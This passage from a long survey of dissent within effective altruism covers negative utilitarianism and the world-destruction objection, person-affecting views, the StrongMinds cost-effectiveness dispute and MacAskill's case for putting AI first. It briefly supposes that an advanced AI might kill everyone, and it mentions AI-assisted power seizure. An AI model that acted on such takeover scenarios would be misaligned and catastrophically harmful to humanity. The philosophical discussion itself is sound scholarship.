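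The two cases involve similar violence, since in both someone kills billions of people without their consent to get a better total. Knutsson thinks killing to prevent suffering is easier to defend, because we already accept some examples of it, such as putting down an injured animal or a police officer shooting a man who is about to murder someone. But Smart's ruler kills the people he means to spare, not an attacker. The injured animal is a better comparison if most lives are as bad as that animal's. Knutsson believes sentient beings as a whole fare terribly. He cites two experts who rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10 and gave caged hens −8 and −7. But few human lives seem that bad to the people living them.

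The cases differ more in what comes afterwards, because the replacement leaves a world full of happy beings and the weapon leaves nothing. A different example separates this from the violence. Suppose an asteroid is about to kill everyone painlessly, and anyone could deflect it by pressing a button. Not pressing it involves no violence, yet a strict negative utilitarian who expects future suffering should not press it, while a classical utilitarian who expects a good future should. Knutsson deliberately focuses on killing, so his comparison answers the charge that negative utilitarians are unusually committed to violence, but not the objection to the empty world.

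He replies that nothing good would be missing, because in his view no experience is better than neutral. He says that even his own major accomplishments mainly brought relief, but readers who remember feeling something better have no reason to agree.

Knutsson doubts that the weapon is the more realistic danger, even though replacing everyone requires a better population as well as a way of killing the present one. He argues that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and that an advanced AI that killed everyone might go on to create far more sentient beings, many of whom could suffer. He thinks the two dangers are about equally likely but does not claim to have settled the matter. His comparison does not answer someone who rejects both theories because both can require killing everyone.

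### What would hold a negative utilitarian back

Popper had listed tolerance and resistance to tyranny alongside the reduction of suffering, and destroying the world looks both intolerant and tyrannical. Smart replied that we resist even benevolent tyrants because tyranny causes misery in the long run, and the weapon would leave no one alive to suffer it. His reply works against any rule whose only purpose is to reduce suffering, but not against a side-constraint that forbids killing whatever the results.

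Adding such a constraint is a principled reply, but anyone who gives it is no longer a utilitarian. They must also explain how a painless killing wrongs the victim if death takes away nothing good. Perhaps the best explanation is that people are entitled to decide for themselves whether to go on living. Even then, the constraint does not require anyone to deflect the asteroid.

Some negative utilitarians instead count a thwarted wish as bad in itself, even if the person never feels the loss. On this view, killing billions of people who want to live is very bad, even if Smart's weapon does it painlessly. But future generations would have thwarted wishes too, and if there were enough of those wishes, killing everyone now could still be the less bad option.

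A more practical reason is that people with unusual values usually achieve more by compromising with everyone else than by fighting them. This depends on others being able to respond, and Smart's weapon would leave nobody alive to do so. Knutsson mentions a speculative way round this. If the universe is large enough to contain many beings who reason as we do, a person who decides to ignore everyone else's values has some evidence that those beings will ignore hers.

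Moral uncertainty gives another reason for restraint. Someone who is 90% confident in strict NU should hesitate before doing something irreversible, because they might be wrong. This reason applies even if the weapon is certain to work, but only for someone who has doubts about NU. It also requires a way to compare what is at stake under different moral theories, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

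In practice, negative utilitarians have strong reasons not to try to kill everyone. The attempt would almost certainly fail and leave the survivors miserable in a more hostile world. Even if it succeeded, sentient life might evolve again, and humans could no longer relieve suffering elsewhere in the universe. But these reasons depend on circumstances that Smart removed from his example, so they show that negative utilitarians need not be dangerous but don't establish that their theory is true.

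### Ord's essay to his friends

In his 2013 essay to friends in the movement, Ord objects to each version of negative utilitarianism separately, then gives one objection that he thinks refutes them all. Knutsson (2016) and Vinding both wrote long replies, Vinding's being the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's “Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian”* (2022).

Against strict negative utilitarianism, Ord imagines a joyful utopia that is about to lose nearly all its happiness, leaving its people with potatoes and muzak but no suffering. A strict negative utilitarian would not care whether they prevented this, which Ord calls devastatingly callous. Pearce replies that only indifference to suffering is callous. Vinding objects that when we imagine people "losing" their happiness, we also imagine them feeling disappointed, which the example rules out. He thinks we should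 ask which world we would create from nothing.

That is a fairer test, but judging by surveys by Caviola and colleagues, most people would probably still create the joyful world. Anyone who thinks happiness has even slight value should at least use it to choose between outcomes with equal suffering, as Ord recommends. Only people who think happiness has no value of its own, as Epicureans and many Buddhists do, have a reason to reject this.

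Ord's next example is aimed at lexical NU, the view that results from letting happiness break ties. Someone in the utopia pricks a thumb on a rose thorn and finds that the scent of the rose more than makes up for it. A lexical negative utilitarian would have to reduce everyone to potatoes and muzak if that were the only way to prevent the prick. Vinding replies that the brief pain has a victim, the experience at that moment, and that pleasure at other moments may not make up for it. He also reverses the example, so that people who are already perfectly content have a small pain and intense bliss forced on them. The reversal makes Ord's conclusion less obvious. But if each moment is a separate victim, the person who smelled the rose has no authority to say that it was worth the prick, which is very hard to believe.

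### From agony to a pinprick

Threshold NU avoids the rose example, because its followers can let happiness outweigh mild pain. Ord's objection to it is a chain of reasoning, here with invented numbers:

1. Rank pains from extreme agony down to a pinprick in 100 steps, each barely noticeable.
2. Suppose that each pain is at most twice as bad as the next one down. Then agony is at most 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times as bad as a pinprick.
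3. One happy year can make up for a pinprick.
4. So about 10³⁰ happy years can make up for one person's agony, and a million times as many can make up for a million people's.

To avoid this conclusion, a believer in thresholds must say either that at some step a slightly more intense pain is infinitely worse than the one before it, or that at some point more happiness stops adding value.

Vinding replies that Ord assumes we can represent all value with ordinary numbers, which rules out thresholds from the start. Knutsson likewise says that a believer in thresholds need only claim that some suffering is worse than any amount of something milder, not that it is "infinitely" worse. Both are right about Ord's wording, but the argument doesn't need numbers. Suppose we line up pains from agony down to a pinprick, each milder than the last. If enough cases of each pain are worse than one case of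 the pain just above it, then enough pinpricks are worse than agony. Anyone who denies that conclusion must reject at least one of these comparisons, or deny that when A is worse than B and B is worse than C, A must be worse than C.

Knutsson's better reply is that the threshold may be vague. Nobody can say which lost hair makes a man bald, but some men are clearly bald. Similarly, there may be no exact point at which pain becomes too severe for happiness to outweigh. This explains why we cannot find the threshold, but the answer to whether happiness can outweigh the pain still changes from yes to no somewhere between mild and severe pain.

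A believer in thresholds could also make the break less abrupt. Suppose that on a ten-point scale, a pain of 9 takes 10 happy years to outweigh, a pain of 9.9 takes 100, a pain of 9.99 takes 1,000, and nothing can outweigh a pain of 10. There is still a break at 10, but the number of happy years needed grows without limit as pain approaches that point.

Knutsson also suggests that the value of happiness could have a ceiling, such as a million units. Happiness could then outweigh 500,000 units of suffering but never two million. However, if each pinprick counts as one unit of suffering and the units keep adding up, no amount of happiness could outweigh two million pinpricks either. The theory would then treat enough pinpricks the same way as the agony it was meant to single out.

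This exchange is roughly a draw. People who believe in a threshold have to accept a break they cannot locate, while classical utilitarians have to accept that enough pinpricks are worse than a million people in agony. Ord himself thinks this problem is less serious than those facing the strict and lexical versions.

### Weak NU and trades that everyone wants

Weak negative utilitarians avoid all these extremes, but Ord asks what they mean by saying that a unit of suffering matters more than a unit of happiness. If a unit measures moral importance, a unit of each matters equally by definition. If it measures how much an experience adds to or takes from a person's well-being, the claim makes sense, but it can require opposing a trade that would make everyone better off. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness. A weak negative utilitarian who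 gives suffering ten times the weight of happiness (*k* = 10) values the trade at 10 − 50 = −40 and must oppose it.

Knutsson discusses a similar objection by the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, about a patient whose remaining life would be well worth living. If she can expect 201 units of happiness and 101 of suffering, she is 100 units better off alive. With *k* = 2, the total is 201 − 202 = −1, so the view implies that we should let her die.

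Knutsson and Vinding answer that units could measure how intense an experience feels. Knutsson suggests using the smallest difference in happiness or suffering that a person can notice. Suffering of a given intensity could then be worse *for the person* than equally intense happiness is good for them. This is coherent if we can compare the intensity of happiness and suffering, and it removes the conflict between what is good for people and what is morally good. But it also removes most of the difference from classical utilitarianism. If suffering already counts for more in each person's well-being, and morality only adds up everyone's well-being, then negative and classical utilitarians both add up well-being and disagree only about how bad suffering is for the person who has it.

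Ord also argues that people accept some suffering for the sake of happiness in everyday life, as when they exercise, work hard to buy nicer food, or run for a bus to get to the theatre on time. Knutsson and Vinding reply that many of these choices reduce suffering overall, since exercise prevents illness and the theatre relieves boredom. For an example without this complication, Knutsson imagines someone who lets a drug company make them ill for a day so that they can buy champagne instead of decent sparkling wine. He thinks it reasonable to call that choice unwise.

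Champagne may well be an unwise choice, but it poorly represents the other things people enjoy. *Toby Ord's Main Argument Against Negative Utilitarianism Is Correct*, a blog post, objects that nearly everyone is pleased when their favourite song comes on the radio, even if they were not bored before. If that pleasure is good for them, then some small discomfort must be worth accepting for it. Vinding is right that people often choose badly, as smokers do, but it would take a strong argument to show that they are wrong every time they accept discomfort for joy.

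He makes a better point when he argues that the objection also applies to classical utilitarianism. Many people would refuse intense suffering in return for a great deal of intense pleasure, and a classical utilitarian might have to impose that trade on them. Classical utilitarians can avoid this if they measure well-being by what people would choose if they fully understood both experiences, but not if they measure it by felt intensity.

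### Murder, hospitals and missing philosophers

Ord claims that many negative utilitarians must think it would be "astoundingly good" if their mothers died, other things equal, and that the best health care system saves as few lives as possible. He concludes that they should copy North Korea's system rather than France's. Vinding answers that Belgium and the Netherlands would be much better models, because patients there can get strong pain relief and voluntary euthanasia. Vinding is surely right, since a collapsing health care system causes a great deal of pain. Knutsson adds that death could at most be "less bad" than living on, and that it may be worse if it cuts short someone's projects. But a strict negative utilitarian who counts only felt suffering has to agree that a painless early death is better for almost anyone, apart from its effects on others.

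Ord says that, to his knowledge, no mainstream philosopher has ever supported NU. Knutsson found several who had supported it or something close to it. The British philosopher J. W. N. Watkins called himself a "sort of negative utilitarian". Thomas Metzinger proposed a "principle of negative utilitarianism", and Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist described themselves as members of "the negative utilitarian family".

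Ord's claim is therefore wrong, at least if it covers weak NU, which he counts as a version of NU. Strict NU has had far fewer academic supporters, though a lack of supporters doesn't make a view false. Arrhenius and Bykvist even endorse the world-destruction argument, presumably against the strict version. Vinding adds that philosophers who give suffering priority without being utilitarians are much more common, and Ord had said that this priority was his real target.

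Ord also suggests that people drawn to NU may really want to help whoever is worst off. He asks whether we would rather spare a very fortunate person a minor pain or give some happiness to someone whose life is wretched. Vinding instead asks whether we would rather spare a fortunate person extreme agony or give wretched people pleasures that do nothing to relieve their misery. Many people would probably help the wretched person in Ord's case and prevent the agony in Vinding's. If so, they care about both who is worst off and how bad the suffering is, and neither concern fully explains the other.

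### Gustafsson's torture case

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Against negative utilitarianism*, accepts that many standard objections to NU have counterparts that are just as damaging to classical utilitarianism. He therefore looks for one that has no counterpart. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's “Against Negative Utilitarianism”*, also by Vinding, quotes his main example. The same people live equally long in both outcomes:

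- **A:** Everyone has a century of pure bliss and then feels one pinprick.
- **B:** One person has a century of torture, and everyone else has a century with no pleasure and no pain.

Suppose each person in outcome A suffers one pinprick, while in outcome B one person is tortured for a century. If the torture is as bad as a billion pinpricks, a negative utilitarian who adds up pain must choose B once there are more than a billion people. Yet A seems better for every person, is more equal, and contains no torture.

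Vinding replies that anyone who thinks no number of pinpricks can be as bad as torture will choose A. He also points out that if we remove the bliss from A, a classical utilitarian has to choose the torture too. He then offers a counterexample to classical utilitarianism. In one outcome, everyone has a neutral century. In the other, one person has a century of torture, while everyone else has 50 years of torture, 50 years of equally intense pleasure and one tiny extra pleasure. With enough people, a classical utilitarian must choose the second outcome, because everyone else's torture and pleasure cancel out and their tiny extra pleasures together outweigh the one person's century of torture.

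This result is horrible, and arguably worse than Gustafsson's, but it is not quite a counterpart. If we add up everyone's well-being, an outcome that is worse for each person must have a lower total, so a classical utilitarian can never prefer it. In Vinding's example, either most people are slightly better off in the second outcome, or the classical utilitarian has overestimated how much the pleasure is worth to them. Gustafsson's example is a more vivid form of Ord's complaint about trades that everyone wants. To escape it, a negative utilitarian who adds up pinpricks must deny that a century of bliss with a pinprick is better for someone than a century of nothing. Vinding notes that Epicureans and many Buddhists deny this.

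Gustafsson has a separate example for people who believe in a threshold for severe pain. In one outcome, everyone has a century of bliss, and then one person briefly feels the mildest pain that counts as severe. In the other, everyone has a century of pain just short of severe. Someone who believes in the threshold must choose the second. Vinding replies that the threshold need not be sharp, so there may be no "mildest severe pain".

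That reply does not help much, because we can use clear cases instead. If the choice is between a second of undeniable agony for one person and a century of moderate toothache for everyone else, the gap between the two pains is no longer tiny, so choosing the toothache is less absurd than before. But it still condemns billions of people to a lifetime of pain to spare one person a second of agony. Believers in thresholds could say that only prolonged agony is beyond compensation, but they would then need a threshold for time as well.

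### Risks of extinction and risks of suffering

Many of these objections apply only to people who judge acts by adding up suffering. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, compares extinction with s-risks without relying on any such theory. He starts from the ethics of imposing risks on other people. Suppose you drive a badly injured person to hospital faster than usual, slightly endangering pedestrians. This seems justified if it is likely to save your passenger from chronic pain, but it would not be if its only purpose were to make someone's pleasure more intense. Knutsson calls the second kind of gain a "pure benefit" because it does not reduce anything bad. He thinks it is especially hard to justify exposing people to a risk of extreme suffering, without their consent, for someone else's pure benefit.

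A happy life that would not otherwise exist may be a pure benefit of this kind, while a larger future population means more possible victims. Knutsson concludes that we should generally try to prevent extinction only in ways that also reduce, or at least do not increase, the risk of severe suffering on a large scale. He suggests moral improvement and preventing conflict as promising examples.

This approach avoids Smart's objection, because a rule against imposing grave risks on people without their consent also counts against killing them. It is less clear that someone who prevents extinction *imposes* the suffering that follows. We do not usually think a doctor who saves a child imposes a risk on everyone that child might later hurt. Survival is also not a pure benefit to people already alive, since most of them want to avoid death and the loss of everything they are working towards. The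 argument is therefore stronger against projects that would greatly increase the number of beings who could suffer, such as settling other planets, than against deflecting an asteroid.

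## Other minority positions inside the movement

Knutsson thinks severe suffering is so bad that he doubts preventing extinction should come first. Effective altruists who weigh happiness and suffering equally can share his doubt if they think people who are never born lose nothing.

### Person-affecting views

On a person-affecting view, one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, imagines that the Earth will explode next year, killing everyone painlessly. If we prevent this, humanity will last another thousand generations, most of them happy, but everyone now alive will suffer in a way that is slightly worse than a painless death. The philosopher Jan Narveson thought that we should improve people's lives but can be "neutral about making happy people". Someone who agrees should let the Earth explode, because saving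 it would be worse for everyone who exists, while someone who thinks that more good lives make a better world should accept almost any harm to the living to save it.

People who hold person-affecting views still want to prevent actual extinction for the sake of people now alive, but they have to weigh AI safety against bed nets on roughly equal terms.

The standard objection is the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous in 1984. He compared two medical programmes. In one, doctors test pregnant women for an illness and treat it, so that 1,000 children a year avoid a disability. In the other, doctors test women who are planning to conceive and advise some of them to wait two months, until a temporary condition has passed. Again, 1,000 healthy children are born instead of 1,000 disabled ones, but they are different children from those who would have been born without the wait,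 because they come from a different egg and sperm.

If the government cancels the second programme, a child born with the disability cannot say that the decision made her worse off, because her life is still well worth living and she would otherwise never have existed. On a person-affecting view, the second programme therefore benefits no child. Parfit thought the two programmes equally worthwhile, and most people agree. The problem extends well beyond medicine, since any large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children. Greaves and MacAskill relied on it when they argued that their critics would have to excuse us from fighting climate change.

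A defender can reply that when the same number of people will exist either way, we should prefer that they be better off, whoever they are. That restores the case for the second programme, but the philosopher John Broome pointed out a new problem. Suppose a couple can have no child, a child with a good life, or a different child with a much better life. If adding a happy person is exactly neutral, having no child is just as good as having either child. Having one child must then be just as good as having the other, which contradicts the defender's claim that we should prefer the much better life.

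Defenders of person-affecting views can avoid this objection by saying that we cannot rank having a child against not having one. Thomas warns that this neutrality tends to extend too far. We might be neutral about creating a happy person even when doing so also helps people who already exist, or neutral between creating good lives and creating bad ones. He sketches versions that avoid some of these results, but they are complicated. The non-identity problem defeats the simplest person-affecting view and makes the others less attractive. People who hold these views can fairly answer that the rival principle, that more good lives are always better, leads to the repugnant conclusion.

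Nobody seems to have counted how many effective altruists hold such views. Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey* reports that in 2022, 46% of respondents agreed that effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good, and 37% disagreed. Some of those who disagreed probably accept that future lives matter but doubt that anyone can predict how to improve them.

### The dispute over StrongMinds

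The Happier Lives Institute (HLI), a charity evaluator, wants to change how donors measure good. It measures how much a programme changes people's ratings of their own lives on a scale from 0 to 10, instead of using moral weights like GiveWell's. One extra point for one person for one year is a wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY. HLI argues that wellbeing is what ultimately matters, and that depression lowers it severely but costs little to treat.

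Its best-known recommendation is StrongMinds, which trains local people, mainly in Uganda and Zambia, to run six-week therapy groups for people with depression. In 2021 HLI estimated that StrongMinds does 12 times as much good per dollar as giving poor families cash. It later lowered this to about 9 times, or 77 WELLBYs per $1,000, which was close to its estimate for bed nets. In March 2023 GiveWell went through the calculation and got 17:

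| Step | HLI | GiveWell |
|---|---|---|
| Initial improvement in depression, in standard deviations | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extra discount for biased answers, unpublished studies and weaker results at scale | none | × 0.51 |
| Multiplier for how long the benefit lasts | × 2.1 | × 1.7 |
| Multiplier for benefits to the rest of the household | × 3.6 | × 1.6 |
| Life-satisfaction points per standard deviation | × 2.17 | × 1.56 |
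| WELLBYs per patient | 13.2 | 1.8 |
| Cost per patient | $170 | $105 |
| WELLBYs per $1,000 | 77 | 17 |

The biggest disagreement was about how much others in the patient's household benefit. HLI assumed that each relative gains 53% as much as the patient, based on three small studies of families in which a child was seriously ill or had been in a road accident. In the accident study, the parents' depression had got worse. After a blogger pointed this out, HLI cut the figure to 38%, which lowered its total to 10.5 WELLBYs per patient, or 62 per $1,000 according to McGuire's reply for HLI. GiveWell used 15% but admitted that this was a guess.

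The Happier Lives Institute's *Response to GiveWell's assessment of StrongMinds* (2023) accepts about half of GiveWell's reduction as well supported or plausible, but rejects the rest, which concerns households and how long the benefits last. A Forum post, *StrongMinds should not be a top rated charity yet*, complained that the charity had promised to keep following up its patients but had published results only for the earliest groups.

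HLI predicted in 2023 that its next estimate would be lower by about 25% or more. The new figure was 30, less than half the earlier 62. McGuire, Dupret and colleagues then raised it to 40 in a November 2024 report, *The wellbeing cost-effectiveness of StrongMinds and Friendship Bench*. They combined 84 randomised trials of psychotherapy in poorer countries with the charity's own records and the only randomised trial of StrongMinds itself.

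That trial found very small effects. Taken alone, it would put StrongMinds at about 7 WELLBYs per $1,000, slightly below cash transfers. McGuire and colleagues give it only 20% of the weight, because it tested a 2019 pilot in which inexperienced young facilitators treated adolescents, and 44% of the participants never came to a session. These are good reasons to discount the trial, but it is the one closest to the charity's actual work, and its result is by far the worst. Attendance is also poor at Friendship Bench, a Zimbabwean charity that HLI rates at 49 WELLBYs per $1,000, where clients attend an average of 1.12 of six possible sessions.

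The two evaluators are now much closer than their totals suggest. McGuire and colleagues estimate that StrongMinds produces 1.80 WELLBYs per patient, the same figure GiveWell gave in 2023. Their total is higher because treating a patient now costs about $45 instead of $105. HLI's current estimate therefore suggests that GiveWell was roughly right about how much the therapy helps, but StrongMinds has become much more cost-effective.

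Whether it is a better buy than bed nets depends on how bad death is. In 2023 both evaluators valued preventing a death roughly as follows:

(average life satisfaction − neutral point) × years gained = (4.95 − 0.5) × 50 = about 222 WELLBYs

The neutral point is the score at which life is no better than being dead. If preventing a death costs $3,000, as HLI assumed, and the neutral point is 0.5, $1,000 spent on nets produces 74 WELLBYs by preventing deaths, plus about 6 by sparing families grief and raising incomes. Raising the neutral point to 3 cuts the total from about 80 to 39, roughly equal to therapy's 40. Some philosophers, following Epicurus, think death is not bad for the person who dies. On their view only the 6 WELLBYs count, so therapy does more good than nets even at GiveWell's lower estimate of 17.

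HLI takes no side on this, but objects that GiveWell chose the assumptions most favourable to saving lives without warning readers that other assumptions would reverse the ranking. That complaint is fair, but a neutral point of 3 implies that everyone who rates their life at 2 would be better off dead, and few of those people seem to think so. HLI's 2023 figures also implied that treating about 20 people for depression is worth as much as saving a child's life, which GiveWell found hard to believe.

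The Happier Lives Institute has not changed its recommendation. Its *Happier Lives Fund* (2026) reports that 67% of the fund's latest payments to charities went to StrongMinds and Friendship Bench. Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024 cause prioritization* reports that 5% of the effective altruists surveyed called mental health a top priority, fewer than for any other cause.

### Growth before measured aid

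John Halstead and Hauke Hillebrandt accept GiveWell's aim of helping people now alive, but think it looks in the wrong place. In a 2020 post on the EA Forum, they drew on the economist Lant Pritchett to argue:

1. Countries have escaped mass poverty mainly through national economic growth.
2. Programmes that researchers can test in randomised trials, such as nets or cash grants, do little to cause such growth.
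3. Research and advocacy can make good economic policy slightly more likely, and cost very little compared with what growth is worth.
4. So the best of this work probably does more good per dollar than GiveWell's top charities.

Some invented numbers show how this could be true. Suppose $10 million of research might lead a country of 50 million people to adopt reforms that raise everyone's consumption by 10% for ten years. On GiveWell's moral weights, a 10% rise is worth about 0.14 units per person per year, so the reforms would be worth about 69 million units. Spent on nets at $3,700 per life saved, the same money would save about 2,700 children, which at 127 units each is worth about 343,000 units. The research is the better choice if its chance of bringing about the reforms is above 0.5%.

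This resembles Acemoglu's criticism of effective altruism, but Halstead and Hillebrandt rely entirely on the movement's own methods, which their opponents can also use to reply. Growth is not neglected, since finance ministries and the World Bank already employ thousands of economists to promote it. Economists also disagree about what starts a boom, and bad advice can do harm. Even a donor who likes the argument cannot easily tell whether a think tank's chance of success is 0.5% or 0.05%, and at 0.05% the nets do ten times as much good.

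Halstead and Hillebrandt estimated that about four person-years of research would be enough to find giving opportunities substantially better than GiveWell's, but they did not claim to have found the right think tank. Their argument is a strong reason to fund that research, but a weaker reason to stop buying bed nets before it is finished.

### Duties, constraints and faith

Most effective altruists are consequentialists, but a sizeable minority hold other moral views. In Rethink Charity's report on the 2019 EA survey, 80.7% of the 2,513 people covered were consequentialists. That share may have changed since then.

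Non-consequentialists can accept a duty to help others, and agree that they should do so effectively, while refusing to lie, steal or break promises to do more good overall. Some also disagree with the majority about where money should go. Contractualists, for instance, think that we should act on principles we could justify to each person affected. Many therefore compare people's claims one at a time, without adding them up.

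On the Ituri figures, a net halves a young child's 1.1% yearly risk of dying for the year and a half it lasts, which cuts the child's risk over that period by about 0.8 percentage points. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, spending $1 billion on AI safety cuts each living person's risk by 0.001 percentage points. Each child's claim to a net is therefore about 800 times stronger than anyone's claim to the AI spending. If the risk from AI is 5% instead of 0.1%, the child's claim is still about 16 times stronger, even though AI safety would then save more lives per dollar.

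The majority reply that the number of people helped must matter to some degree. If we only compared individual claims, we would have to spend a fortune rescuing one trapped miner when the same money could vaccinate millions of people and prevent hundreds of deaths, because each vaccine reduces one person's risk only slightly. Contractualists have proposed ways to avoid this conclusion, but any view that lets many small reductions in risk outweigh one large one moves back towards adding up benefits across people.

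Religious effective altruists usually start from a duty their faith already imposes. A Muslim who owes zakat must give a fixed share of their wealth, usually 2.5%, to specified groups such as the poor, but can still ask which charity reaches those people most cheaply. Christians can draw on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which the neighbour one must love is a stranger. The group EA for Christians has also discussed Jesus's advice to be "shrewd as snakes and innocent as doves", which can be read as advice to be effective within moral limits.

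Faith can also make maximising more dangerous. Someone who believes in eternal life and only maximises expected value would have to put saving souls above every earthly cause, however small the chance of success. Believers can avoid this by treating help for the poor as a command in its own right. A secular effective altruist will object that the command then protects some uses of money from comparison with better ones, much as Snowden's attachment to her library did.

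Religious people are a small part of the movement. In the 2019 EA Survey, about 86% of respondents were atheist, agnostic or non-religious, and 5.4% were Buddhist. Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022* reports that 80% were non-religious. In a survey by EA for Christians, most of the members who responded said the group had not changed their giving or career. They seemed to value it more for its community.

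### Should AI come first?

In October 2025 MacAskill proposed that effective altruism make the arrival of advanced AI a central concern. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, he writes that some colleagues think the movement has done its job by drawing attention to AI and can now fade away, while others want it to return to global health, animals and effective giving.

MacAskill rejects both. He expects AI to change nearly everything within a decade or so, and thinks AI safety, in the usual sense of keeping AI under control, covers only part of what could go wrong. For example, a small group might use AI to seize power, or people might create AI systems that can suffer and then mistreat them. Few people work on these problems, whereas a technical safety researcher can start on about $1 million a year, including shares. He suggests that about 15% of effective altruists should work mainly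 on causes outside the movement's traditional ones, rising to 30% or more. He would also like about half of the movement's online debate to be about the transition to advanced AI.

He wants work on global health and animals to continue, and admits that the new fields still have too few organisations to employ many people. But he worries that "principles first", a slogan he supports, has become an excuse for keeping the same causes whatever happens.

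A commenter on the essay defends existing work, arguing that effective altruists do not need a stream of new ideas to do good on a large scale. He mentions that GiveWell had raised $310 million in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy. He adds that large charities take decades to build, so people who have spent years gaining skills and contacts in one field should be slow to leave it. MacAskill replies that the question in EA is whether its members are doing the *most* good, not just a lot. He finds it hard to believe that priorities set before such rapid change will still be right during it.

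MacAskill's reply shows that priorities should change, but not that his list is the right one. A donor who puts global health first can agree that AI will transform the world and still doubt that anyone knows how to prevent an AI-assisted coup, or would notice if their efforts had failed. GiveWell, by contrast, can check some of its estimates against what happened. MacAskill's argument is stronger for students, who will not finish training for several years and so have time to prepare for fields that barely exist.

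People who put animals first have a different complaint, because they receive much less than even their fellow effective altruists think they should. Pedersen and Moss asked respondents in 2024 how the movement should divide its resources. Their averages can be set beside Moore's estimates of where the network's money went in 2025:

| | Members' preferred share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people in the near term | 37% | about 55% |
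| Long-term and catastrophic risks | 35% | about 30% |
| Animals | 24% | about 10% |

The categories do not match exactly, and the first actual figure combines global health with climate change, but the gap for animals is too large for these differences to explain. Large donors decide where most of the money goes, and their preferences may differ from those of survey respondents.

No cause has majority support. In the same survey, 35% called AI a top priority, 30% said so of global health and 21% of animal welfare, and respondents could choose more than one. In 2022, Elsey and Moss found that 47% of the most engaged respondents gave their top rating only to long-term causes, while 13% gave it only to near-term human ones. Among the less engaged, 26% gave it only to long-term causes and 31% only to near-term human ones. MacAskill's plan would therefore be a smaller change for the movement's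 most engaged members than for the less engaged.

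## How dissent has been received inside the movement

Anyone in effective altruism who gives suffering extra weight, or doubts that AI should come first, can expect most of the movement's leaders to disagree. Those leaders have long said they want to hear such people anyway. Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022), in *Announcing a contest*, call a willingness "to question and be questioned" part of what makes effective altruism special. In practice, effective altruists have paid well for criticism of their calculations and their philosophy, but people who criticise the movement's leaders and funders have often been afraid to do so openly.

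### A habit of self-criticism

In *A critique of effective altruism* (2013), Kuhn, who ran an effective altruist student group at Harvard, followed Nick Bostrom's suggestion to build the strongest case you can against something you believe. His main charge was that effective altruists were "pretending to actually try". He argued that they knew the difference between looking for what helps most and doing something that merely sounds helpful, but then settled for whichever respectable option appealed to them. For example, many gave to global health charities because GiveWell recommended them, although GiveWell had chosen global health because there was enough data to evaluate, not because it was known to be the best cause. Kuhn also asked why the Gates Foundation had not already funded the Against Malaria Foundation if it was so cost-effective.

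Kuhn thought it "a huge red flag" that nobody inside the movement had written a substantial critique before. One commenter found even Kuhn's critique too gentle, because its remedy was for effective altruists to become more introspective, which they already liked to think they were. The commenter suggested a harder exercise, which was to imagine deciding in ten years that your work for EA had been a huge waste of time, and to ask why. Another effective altruist, who thought Kuhn had missed some of the most serious problems, soon wrote *Another critique of effective altruism*.

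Outsiders were slower to criticize the movement. An early post, *The Outside Critics of Effective Altruism*, surveyed the criticism so far and found little from anyone but "a few insiders and a few fanatics". It cites the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that friendly critics have little reason to point out a flaw their audience won't notice.

The movement now has plenty of self-criticism. At one count, 490 posts on the EA Forum carried the tag for criticism of effective altruism. Some members think there is too much. In *calebp's Shortform*, calebp argues that public criticism of small projects discourages people from starting new ones and almost never leads to a clear improvement. In *Criticism is sanctified in EA*, Elmore (2024) wants critics to show results, like anyone else who claims to be doing good. These complaints are good evidence that criticism is common on the Forum, but the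 most important subjects could still go uncriticized.

### The 2022 contest

Vaintrob and colleagues ran the Criticism and Red Teaming Contest with money from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. "Red teaming" means looking for the strongest case against a plan, whatever you think of it yourself. The organisers wanted to reward entries according to how far they changed the judges' minds about something important. They received 341 entries and gave $120,000 to 31 of them:

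- $25,000 went to Alex Bates, who rebuilt GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model and criticised it for not showing how uncertain the results were.
- $20,000 went to Jennifer Lin for a review of an influential forecast of when transformative AI would arrive.
- $20,000 went to Lukas Gloor for an essay on population ethics. He argues that everyone must meet a minimal standard of decency towards others, and that what to do beyond that is largely up to the individual.
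- Seven runners-up won $5,000 each. They included Nielsen, for the essay that introduced "EA judo", and a critic of Open Philanthropy's spending on criminal justice reform.
- Twenty others won $1,000 each, among them Thorstad for his model of existential risk and Vinding for a reply to MacAskill on creating happy people.

The organisers had also offered a possible $100,000 for work likely to change the movement's course very significantly, but nobody won it.

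GiveWell made the clearest change in response to criticism. Researchers at the Happier Lives Institute won $1,000 for showing a fault in its analysis of deworming, which assumed that the long-term benefits stay constant. They argued that the benefits fade. In December 2022 GiveWell expected the correction to lower its estimate of deworming's cost-effectiveness by 10% to 30%, which would have affected $2 million to $8 million of funding. It gave the institute another $20,000. The following year Cohen, in *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*, credited the institute's criticism for the change.

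GiveWell also held its own contest, which drew 49 entries and about 100 separate suggestions. GiveWell expected them to shift some money between programmes, but not to add or remove a recommended charity.

Criticism of basic principles has had less visible effects. A judge who read 170 of the 2022 entries reports in *What I learned from the criticism contest* that most people made the same points, some dating from 2011, and that many academics were attacking EA as it had been in 2015. The judge thinks fundamental criticism works slowly, by changing what a reader notices, and that after about three years the reader is a different person and has forgotten the essay that started the change. This probably happens to some people, but outsiders can't tell whether a criticism is persuading people slowly or not at all.

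### Which criticism wins prizes

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz submitted an entry criticising the contest itself. *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* lists 21 assumptions that he thinks effective altruists treat as settled, including utilitarianism, quantification and the value of recruiting others. He argues that the organisers invited criticism of EA's tactics and strategy but discouraged people from questioning those assumptions.

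Mowshowitz's evidence is a close reading of the rules. The judges would consider whether an entry changed their minds, whether it was "constructive", and whether it mattered for the movement's ability to do the most good. A critic who thinks "the most good" is the wrong aim will struggle to meet the last condition. Requiring criticism to be constructive puts off people who have found a fault but don't know how to fix it, and Mowshowitz says organisations often use this requirement to avoid hearing about problems.

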